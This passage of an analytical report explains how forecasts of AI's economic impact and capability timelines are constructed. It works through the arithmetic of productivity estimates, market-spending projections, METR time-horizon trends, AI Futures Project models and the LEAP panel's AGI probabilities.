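Economists use the same raw material but state the formula openly. The best-known example is the low estimate by Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in April 2024. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a rule for turning small savings into an economy-wide figure. If tasks that make up 1% of the economy become 10% cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by 1% × 10%, or 0.1%. For AI over ten years, Acemoglu's inputs were:

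Share of output affected × average cost saving = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

Each of the two numbers is itself a product:

Share affected = 19.9% (tasks exposed to AI) × 23% (exposed tasks where using AI pays) = 4.6%

Average cost saving = 27% (labour cost saved) × about 53% (labour's share of the cost) = 14.4%

The April 2024 draft put labour's share at 57%, which gives a cost saving of 15.4% and a total of 0.71%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes the 0.71% figure, and both versions still circulate. Acemoglu thought even 0.71% was probably too high, because the available studies covered tasks that are fairly easy for AI. He cut the draft estimate to less than 0.55% to allow for harder tasks.

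The inputs come from only a few studies. The 19.9% is based on a 2023 study that rated which tasks large language models could speed up. The 23%, from research on computer vision, is the share of vision tasks that US firms could profitably automate at the costs of the time. The 27% is the average of the results of two experiments. In the first, ChatGPT saved professionals 40% of their time on writing tasks, and in the second, an AI assistant raised the output of customer service staff by 14%.

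Summaries can easily omit one of these steps. In a review of such estimates, BNP Paribas describes Acemoglu's result as assuming full automation of the exposed tasks, but his result assumes that only 23% of them are automated.

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses Acemoglu's formula with different inputs. The table shows Acemoglu's 0.66%, then the results of substituting Aghion and Bunel's inputs one at a time and all four together.

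| Input replaced | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain | Multiple of 0.66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.66% | 1 |
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 1.99% | 3.0 |
| Exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 1.43% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 0.98% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of cost | about 53% | 57% | 0.70% | 1.1 |
| All four | – | – | 6.84% | 10.4 |

Spread over ten years, 6.84% is about 0.68 percentage points a year, compared with less than 0.07 for Acemoglu. Different estimates of exposure account for the largest part of the gap. Acemoglu took his from a study that rated tasks, while Aghion and Bunel took their 60% from one that looked at the abilities occupations require. An occupation can depend heavily on abilities that AI has and still include many tasks that AI cannot do, so the 60% probably overstates the share of output exposed. Aghion and Bunel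 acknowledge that their source doesn't measure a share of GDP, but they expect the share it does measure to be similar.

Aghion and Bunel make a stronger case about the share of tasks where using AI is cost-effective. Acemoglu's figure of 23% holds only if AI gets no cheaper for ten years. They used an estimate that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% within a decade. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80%.

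Their range runs from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. They call 0.68 a median, but it is really a chosen case. It uses the top of their range for labour savings (27–40%) and a value near the top of their range for exposure (18.5–68%). The midpoint of every range gives

43.25% × 51.5% × 33.5% × 57% = 4.3% over ten years

or about 0.43 points a year. That is still six times Acemoglu's figure, and close to the 0.25 to 0.6 points in *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper that models each sector separately and adds explicit adoption rates. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, worked through 65 US industries and arrived at up to 0.9.

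Labour savings look unimportant in the table because the two values are close together, and both come from trials of early tools. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* instead allows the tools to improve. In the experiments behind *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), people with AI were 81.3% more productive than people without it, and each further year of progress in the leading models cut the time per task by 8%. After five years, the midpoint of the decade, tasks would take 0.92⁵ = 66% as long, so assisted workers would produce 2.75 times as much per hour as unassisted ones, a gain of 175%. The paper's formula is then

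19.9% × 175.1% × 57% = about 20% over ten years

This is thirty times Acemoglu's result, but much of the difference comes from two changes unrelated to better AI. The formula omits the 23%, so it treats AI as profitable for every exposed task. It also uses a 175% productivity gain where Acemoglu's formula uses a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 36% of the time for each task, a saving of 64%. Using 64% gives a result of about 7%, and restoring the 23% lowers it to 1.7%. Better tools therefore still raise the estimate to about two and a half times Acemoglu's, though Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes and becomes less reliable as the savings grow.

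### Market sizing

Market research firms estimate what customers spend on AI now and project that amount forward. Gartner (2026), one of the two largest such firms, builds its forecast of IT spending mainly from the sales of more than a thousand vendors. Its main rival, IDC, also uses information from buyers. IDC's *Worldwide Wallet*, a guide to one of its data sets, lists vendor inputs, buyer inputs and a "solver" that helps to reconcile them. Even the figures for past years are estimates, because few companies report their AI sales separately.

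Gartner forecast in November 2026 that worldwide AI spending would reach $4 trillion in 2027, 47.5% more than in 2026. *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), a report on the forecast by the Chinese technology site IT之家, includes a fuller table, with totals of $2.75 trillion for 2026 and $4.05 trillion for 2027. Infrastructure makes up about 59% of the 2027 total, and generative AI models account for $51 billion, a little over 1%.

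IDC's forecast for AI servers and storage shows how the projection works. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) starts from $318 billion in 2025 and reaches $1.21 trillion in 2030, which IDC describes as growth of about 30% a year:

$318 billion × 1.306⁵ = $1.21 trillion

At 25% annual growth, the 2030 figure would be $970 billion, and at 35% it would be $1.43 trillion. IDC also expects growth to vary from year to year, with 56% in 2026, an average of about 30% a year from 2027 to 2029, and 12% in 2030. A reader could question both the sharp slowdown in 2030 and the strong growth in 2026. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was $89.7 billion, almost the same as in the previous quarter. To reach $497 billion for the year, spending must average $136 billion in the remaining three quarters, about 50% more than in the first.

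Revisions to a forecast show which assumption most affects the result. In October 2025, IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758Bn USD Mark by 2029* (2025) gave the forecast for 2029 in its title. By February the figure was $902 billion, according to Fernandez (2026), and by July it was $1.08 trillion. The entire increase between February and July came from the growth rate, which rose from about 28% to 36% a year for 2025–2029. IDC's figure for 2025 fell over the same period, from a projected $334 billion to $318 billion.

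Firms' totals for AI spending can differ widely because each firm decides what to count. Whalen's presentation *The AI Supercycle* (2026) gives IDC's total for 2026 as $940 billion, about a third of Gartner's. Gartner's infrastructure category alone includes servers, rented computing, network equipment, chips and devices. Gartner (2025) named AI features in phones and PCs as a leading reason spending would pass $2 trillion in 2026, though many people would have bought those phones anyway. Such a total can also count the same hardware more than once, as a chip, as part of a server and as rented computing, unless the analyst removes the overlap.

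Gartner's and IDC's headline totals differ widely, but the firms nearly agree where their categories match. Gartner expects $528 billion of spending on AI servers in 2026, and IDC's figure includes about $485 billion for servers, if servers keep their first-quarter share.

Spending also rises when prices do. Gartner attributes part of next year's 81% growth in server spending to higher memory prices, so not all of the added spending will buy more computing. Whalen's figures for PCs show the same effect. IDC expects sales to fall from 285 million machines in 2025 to 252 million in 2027, and the average price to rise from $946 to $1,117. Buyers would then spend 4% more for 12% fewer computers.

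### Company guidance and the consensus

Analysts at banks and brokers model companies one by one. They start with guidance, the figures that managers give investors for the coming quarter or year, and check it against suppliers' orders and limits on capacity such as electricity and chip production. If a cloud company says it will invest $100 billion next year, an analyst might assume that 60% will go to servers and half of that to one chip designer, which gives the designer $30 billion of sales from this customer. The analyst repeats the calculation for other customers, then checks whether factories can make that many chips. Data firms average the results from all analysts covering the company to produce the consensus forecast.

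Guidance is unusually good evidence for the near term, because companies have often signed the contracts already. IDC calls the spending plans of the largest cloud companies the most reliable leading indicator of demand for infrastructure. Beyond a year or two, analysts have to assume that the plans continue. Market research firms rely on the same plans. Gartner's September 2025 forecast explicitly assumed that the largest cloud companies would keep raising their investment. When the Gartner, IDC and bank consensus forecasts all rise in the same month, the increases may therefore all reflect the same news.

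Averaging removes less error than people expect when everyone uses the same source. If each of n analysts has a typical error of σ, and ρ measures how strongly their errors move together (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), the typical error of the consensus is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 20 analysts are each typically wrong by 10% and their errors are independent, their average forecast will typically be wrong by about 2.2%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the average will typically be wrong by 9%, hardly better than a single analyst.

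Banks also publish long-range totals. According to TechNews' *小摩上調預測，2030 年全球 AI 基建支出估達 5.5 兆美元* (2026), JPMorgan's analysts forecast in June that AI and data-centre spending would reach about $5.5 trillion by 2030, with about $4.1 trillion of that borrowed. This is almost certainly a cumulative total, although the wording could also mean spending in 2030 alone, because anyone is unlikely to borrow $4.1 trillion for data centres in one year. The forecast was $400 billion higher than in November 2025.

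The debt figure shows what else must happen for the forecast to come true. At an interest rate of 5%, interest on $4.1 trillion of debt is $205 billion a year, before any of the principal is repaid. Lenders will provide that much only if they expect AI revenue to cover the payments, so a spending forecast for 2030 implies a revenue forecast that the bank may not have published. Gartner itself warned in October 2026 that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030, meaning a write-down of assets that turn out to be worth less than they cost.

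### The Hype Cycle

Gartner's best-known technology forecast, the Hype Cycle, is a curve of expectations over time, with no numbers on its vertical axis. After a "trigger", expectations climb to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", drop into a "Trough of Disillusionment", and recover along a "Slope of Enlightenment" to a "Plateau of Productivity". Analysts place each technology on the curve and estimate how long it will take to reach the plateau, in broad bands such as two to five years.

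Gartner predicted that AI would be in the "Trough of Disillusionment" throughout 2026. It concluded that businesses would mostly get AI from their existing software suppliers, and seldom as part of a bold new project. They would need to predict the returns better before they could use AI on a large scale. This advice is useful to a software company planning its sales, and readers can check the claim about who sells AI.

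The position on the curve is much harder to check. No measurement settles whether a technology is in the trough, and the curve fits almost any history, since expectations for most new products rise and fall at some point. A technology that never recovers may have failed, or may still be in the trough. The stage also doesn't directly show whether spending will rise or fall. Gartner (2026) forecast in January that AI spending would grow 44% this year, from $1.76 trillion to $2.53 trillion, even with AI in the trough. Both can be true because cloud companies were doing most of the buying, while the disappointed customers were ordinary businesses.

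### What these methods take as given

Task-exposure estimates treat AI's abilities as fixed near their last measured level. This matters more over longer horizons. If the time AI-assisted workers need for a task falls by 8% a year, as in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, a forecast for next year that ignores the improvement is off by 8%, much less than the usual uncertainty about adoption. Over ten years the time falls by 57% (0.92¹⁰ = 0.43), which is a serious mistake to ignore. The assumption also fails suddenly when AI becomes able to do a new kind of task, because the exposed share then jumps, as it did in McKinsey's 2023 revision.

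Other forecasters assume that AI will follow the pattern of an earlier technology. Aghion and Bunel's second estimate, that AI would add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year to productivity growth, is based on electricity and computing. Productivity in Europe grew 1.8% a year before the First World War and 3.1% a year in 1921–1932, when factories were adopting electricity, a rise of 1.3 points. The computing boom in the United States raised growth by 0.8 points, from 1.4% to 2.2%. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, projected forward from past investment in software and related assets. *AI as an Innovation*, MS2Discovery's announcement of his lecture, gives up to 1 point a year for the United States and 0.3 for Europe.

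These analogies include the slow reorganisation of firms, which task studies leave out, and they are reasonable as long as people still have to redesign the work. Their weakness is that the forecast depends on the chosen start date. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. Aghion and Bunel date the rise of machine learning to the 1990s, so they infer that gains from AI will come in the next few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put those gains in the 2050s. The comparison also attributes all of the 1920s acceleration in productivity to electricity, though some of it may have come from Europe's rebuilding after the First World War.

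Both approaches usually leave out AI's effect on research. Making tasks cheaper raises growth only until every firm has adopted the tools, while faster discovery can raise it year after year. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of Acemoglu's paper, argues that even a mild change, such as more fields using heavy computing to make advances, could double productivity growth. If growth doubled from 1% to 2% a year, productivity after ten years would be about 10% higher than otherwise, fifteen times Acemoglu's total. Aghion and Bunel say their own estimate may be a lower bound because it omits this effect, but that weak competition among the firms that control data and computing power could reduce the gains.

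Nobody has a good measurement of the research effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews models in which the steps of research that AI cannot speed up hold back the rest, and one in which growth can still accelerate without limit if automation advances fast enough. Leaving the effect out is defensible when the evidence is this poor, but the resulting estimate covers only one channel and is not a forecast of AI's whole effect on the economy.

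Analysts can fairly reply that their clients have commercial questions rather than questions about what AI will be able to do. A bank lending against a data centre needs to know whether tenants will pay rent in 2028, and a software company needs to know what customers will buy next year. Both depend on much besides capability, including obstacles that a better model would not remove by itself. IDC says that shortages of electricity and memory, export controls and conflict in the Middle East could slow spending on AI infrastructure. In April it published a downside case for the war, in which growth in all IT spending in 2026 would fall from 9.4% to 5.9%. Gartner (2026) found that ordinary businesses had limited appetite for disruptive change and that their technology chiefs struggled to prove that AI projects were worth the money.

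This defence is strong for a forecast of next year's server sales, because contracts and construction times limit how much sales can change. It is much weaker for ten-year estimates of productivity or employment, because what firms find worth adopting in 2035 will depend heavily on what AI can do by then.

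## How trends and models are turned into dates

Forecasters mostly use one of two methods to estimate what AI will be able to do in 2030 or 2035. Some measure AI's abilities over several years and extend the trend. Others model the inputs to progress, such as computing power and research effort, and calculate when there will be enough to build a given kind of AI. Like the economists' formulas, each method depends on at least one number that nobody has measured.

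### Timing people and testing models

The trend that forecasters use most comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR explains its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. The length of each task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Each AI model tries every task six times, and a program checks the results.

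METR next fits a curve to each model's results. The curve gives the chance p that the model completes a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. According to tdko, a user of the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. Those two points imply that k is about 0.8 and that GPT-5 has a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

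The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knew the project would often finish faster.

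### Extending the trend

When METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, they grow roughly exponentially. If H₀ is today's horizon and d is the time it takes to double, the horizon after time t is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Blockchain News reports an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes (3.1 hours) for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026. Eight months later, the formula gives

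Doubling every seven months: 3.1 × 2^(8/7) = 6.8 hours

Doubling every four months: 3.1 × 2^(8/4) = 12.4 hours

To get a date, the forecaster chooses a target horizon H and solves for t:

t = d × log₂(H/H₀)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 5.75 doublings from 3.1 hours. That takes 40 months if the doubling time is seven months, which gives a date of summer 2029, or 23 months if it is four, which gives early 2028. The starting level matters less, because if METR's measurement were double the true value, the date would be only one doubling time later.

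The doubling time depends on which years the forecaster counts. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 135 days for 2025 up to August, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the whole history. After METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its long-run figure was 196 days. A long window includes more models, but a short one is better if something has changed, such as how companies train AI.

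METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports the main figures: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubled every seven months.

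The 40-hour working week is presumably a 50% horizon, so it isn't comparable with the 6.8 and 12.4 hours above. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about seven hours.

Even a simple extrapolation usually includes some judgement. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than that trend (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March she considered her forecast much too low.

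### Few long tasks, and tidy ones

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Near the top of the range of task lengths, a model fails few of the tasks, so one or two results can move the curve a long way. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The November update added much longer tasks.

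The small number of tasks caused a different problem when horizons were shorter. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only about 14 tasks covered the range that mattered most at the time, roughly 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and that many of them were cybersecurity contests. A company that trained its model on such contests could raise the model's horizon without making it much better at anything else.

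The trend has proved less sensitive to errors in the human times than the individual horizons have. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for such errors. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that affects all models equally shifts the whole line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would change the slope.

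The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range between about 2023 and early 2025, so the uneven scale may explain some of the fast growth in those years, but it can't explain fast growth since then.

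A more serious objection is that the test tasks are tidier than real work. They come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of a particular company, and have answers that a program can check. METR itself found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. In its November update, models designed new AI evaluations, which takes judgement, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

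*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's success on work inside the companies. For 1 September 2026, Naam estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on METR-style tasks. That is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the horizon of about 9 minutes for Google's.

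Naam probably overstates the gap. He converted the 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than taking it from a METR measurement. METR's newest result suggests only about seven hours. Some of the internal tasks may also be impossible. If 15% of them were, a model that completed 90% of the rest would succeed on only 77% overall, so it would have no 80% horizon.

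But if the gap really is 133-fold, and horizons on real work grow as fast as those on tests, then real-work horizons are seven doublings behind, or about two years at 3.6 months per doubling. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels, which supports the assumption of equal growth. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the test trend, but four months of figures from one company are too few to settle this. If the slower growth continues, dates based on the test trend could be wrong by far more than two years.

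### Starting from the brain

Before METR's trend, the best-known model of AI timelines started from biology. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used it in 2020 to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

She started from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, though the figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. She then considered several ways of working out how much computation the training would need. The lowest was what a brain performs while growing up:

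10¹⁵ calculations a second × 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) = 10²⁴

Ajeya Cotra's highest estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI was all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ floating-point operations. She gave most of the weight to mid-range estimates based on how much data large neural networks need. She then projected chip prices, algorithmic progress and companies' budgets to estimate when a training run of each size would become affordable.

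Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to start the transformation.

The highest requirement is 10¹⁷ times the lowest. If affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold every two years, the two would be met 34 years apart. Cotra could measure chip prices well, but her date depended mostly on how much weight she gave each biological comparison. Meeting the lowest requirement has already proved insufficient, since outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at more than 10²⁵ calculations. Still, Cotra stated every assumption, and later modellers kept her basic plan of comparing the computation AI needs with what companies can supply.

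### When AI speeds up AI research

The inputs to Cotra's model grew at rates that did not depend on AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, adds a feedback loop. In its model, better AI does more of the coding and chooses better experiments, which speeds up research and produces better AI sooner.

The group's main model tracks "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The group has to set the level of effective compute at which AI can take over coding. It calls this milestone Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At first the group used METR's horizons to set that level. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, one based on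 revenue and the other, the group's favourite, on how much AI already speeds up programmers.

They also give a simplified version of the speed-up method, which leaves out the feedback loop. It assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 at the Automated Coder stage:

log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] × 5 months = 21 months, or May 2028

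The table changes one input at a time. The alternatives are all values that the August post mentions.

| Input changed | Time from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 4 (a survey of Anthropic's staff) | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2 (top of the range in a METR study) | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months (staff surveys, adjusted) | 15 months | November 2027 |
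| Speed-up of 32 needed (the full model's median) | 25 months | September 2028 |

The present speed-up from AI matters most here, and the evidence for it is poor. Programmers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR thinks its study underestimates the benefit, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a fast but plausible path, though most of its authors' own medians were somewhat later. By the end of that year, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it earlier, to mid-2028, and the August and November updates moved the dates earlier again.

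| Published | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Authors' medians: May to November 2027 |

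The last change is larger than it looks, because the superhuman AI researcher milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder one. It is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

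### What changed in November

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, name one report as the biggest reason for the revision, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that Anthropic's combined benchmark score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The group's figure for AI's own contribution follows from these two numbers:

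1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.7

At that pace, a year's normal progress takes seven months. This is a bigger change than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster staff don't provide.

Both inputs are uncertain. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be only 1.08. If AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80%, the contribution would be 1.45. Outsiders can't reduce this uncertainty much because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

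The group then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Median or projected date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research speed-up per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
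| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the most suspicion. The group ran the full model many times with different values for its uncertain inputs and threw out every run that didn't match the new estimate. But even in Kokotajlo's version, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance, so the group kept only runs that it had thought very unlikely three months before. The miss may mean that the inputs were wrong or that the model's structure was wrong, and filtering can correct only the inputs. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion.

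*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several other people who changed their forecasts at the same time, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. They were all responding to the METR report, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

### Whether data or assumptions drive a date

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Its central complaint was that the date hardly depended on the data. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, all later ones together take

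4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

counting the first, after which the horizon is infinite, whatever it was at the start. The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of one working month from two very different starting points.

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 months | 22 months |
| 1 minute | 53 months | 30 months |

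A measurement 60 times lower delays the forecast date by almost two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by only eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last.

Eli Lifland, who had worked on the model, accepted some of titotal's corrections but defended the accelerating curve. He argued that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks, and that an AI that can do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, which doubling at a steady rate never reaches. These are reasonable arguments for some acceleration, but they give little basis for deciding whether each doubling should take 10% less time than the last or 2% less.

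The data since then have been mixed. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than a curve that rises to infinity. tdko noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes in August 2025, while the accelerating line in *AI 2027* reached four hours at the end of that year. Mythos Preview came much closer a few months later, at 3.1 hours, and Lifland and Kokotajlo now put overall progress at about three-quarters of the scenario's pace. The fall in the doubling time from about seven months to 3.6 is consistent with either an accelerating curve or a single move to a faster steady rate.

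By August 2026 the group said that its horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The group found it somewhat encouraging that its three methods gave similar dates, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because the same people chose the uncertain inputs for all three.

A reader can repeat titotal's test on any model whose formula is published by halving or doubling the latest measurement, seeing how far the date moves, and then doing the same with an input that the forecasters chose by judgement. If only the second change matters, the date mostly reflects their opinion, which may still be well informed. The reader can also count the doublings between the measurements and the forecast's target. A target of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is seven doublings past the 16 hours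 at which METR's older tasks became unreliable.

When several people use the same model, their disagreement shows how much their forecasts depend on judgement. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and data, but their medians for Automated Coder were 26 months apart. Kokotajlo's 90th-percentile date was April 2030, and Lifland's was October 2070.

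## Putting forecasts on the same scale

Kokotajlo and Lifland at least forecast the same milestone with the same model. Most forecasts that people compare have less in common. In spring 2026 the expert median for AGI on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, was 2050, while a group of AI safety leaders had given a median of 2033 in February. The two groups used different definitions of AGI, and the 2050 date depended on a condition. Four steps make such forecasts comparable:

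1. Write down the exact event, including who decides whether it has happened.
2. Look for conditions. If a forecast applies only if something else happens, multiply it by the chance of that happening. If nobody has estimated that chance, keep the condition attached.
3. Note which statistic the source reports, such as a median date, a mean probability, a pooled curve or a share of respondents.
4. Convert every forecast into probabilities for the same years.

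The third step matters because only some statistics can be converted reliably. If the median of a group's 50% dates is 2033, half the group gives AGI at least an even chance by 2033, so the group's median probability of AGI by then is 50%. A mean date can't be converted this way, because a few extreme answers can distort it. A share of respondents, such as the 22% of safety leaders who gave AGI at least an even chance by 2030, can't be converted this way either.

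### Statements with no event to forecast

Several of the best-known recent statements about AGI can't be put on a common scale because they don't specify what would count as AGI. OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (reported in Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (reported in Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Neither company gave a definition or a test. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

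The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year, but Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this one has no definition to grade it by.

Readers who supply their own definition have many to choose from. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades and finds that none is generally accepted. Naming a test still leaves details to settle, such as which software the model runs with. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A forecast that Astra would score at least 90% would have been correct only with the second.

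### LEAP's AGI dates, multiplied out

The Forecasting Research Institute put its AGI question to the LEAP panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the institute's summary describes the bar as *top* human performance, which is a considerably higher standard, so it is better to quote the forecast with the full definition.

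The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. The panellists then gave dates on the assumption that it would, and the medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The institute's own heading gives 2050 without the condition. Removing the condition takes one multiplication per date:

By 2039: 80% × 25% = 20%

By 2050: 80% × 50% = 40%

By 2065: 80% × 75% = 60%

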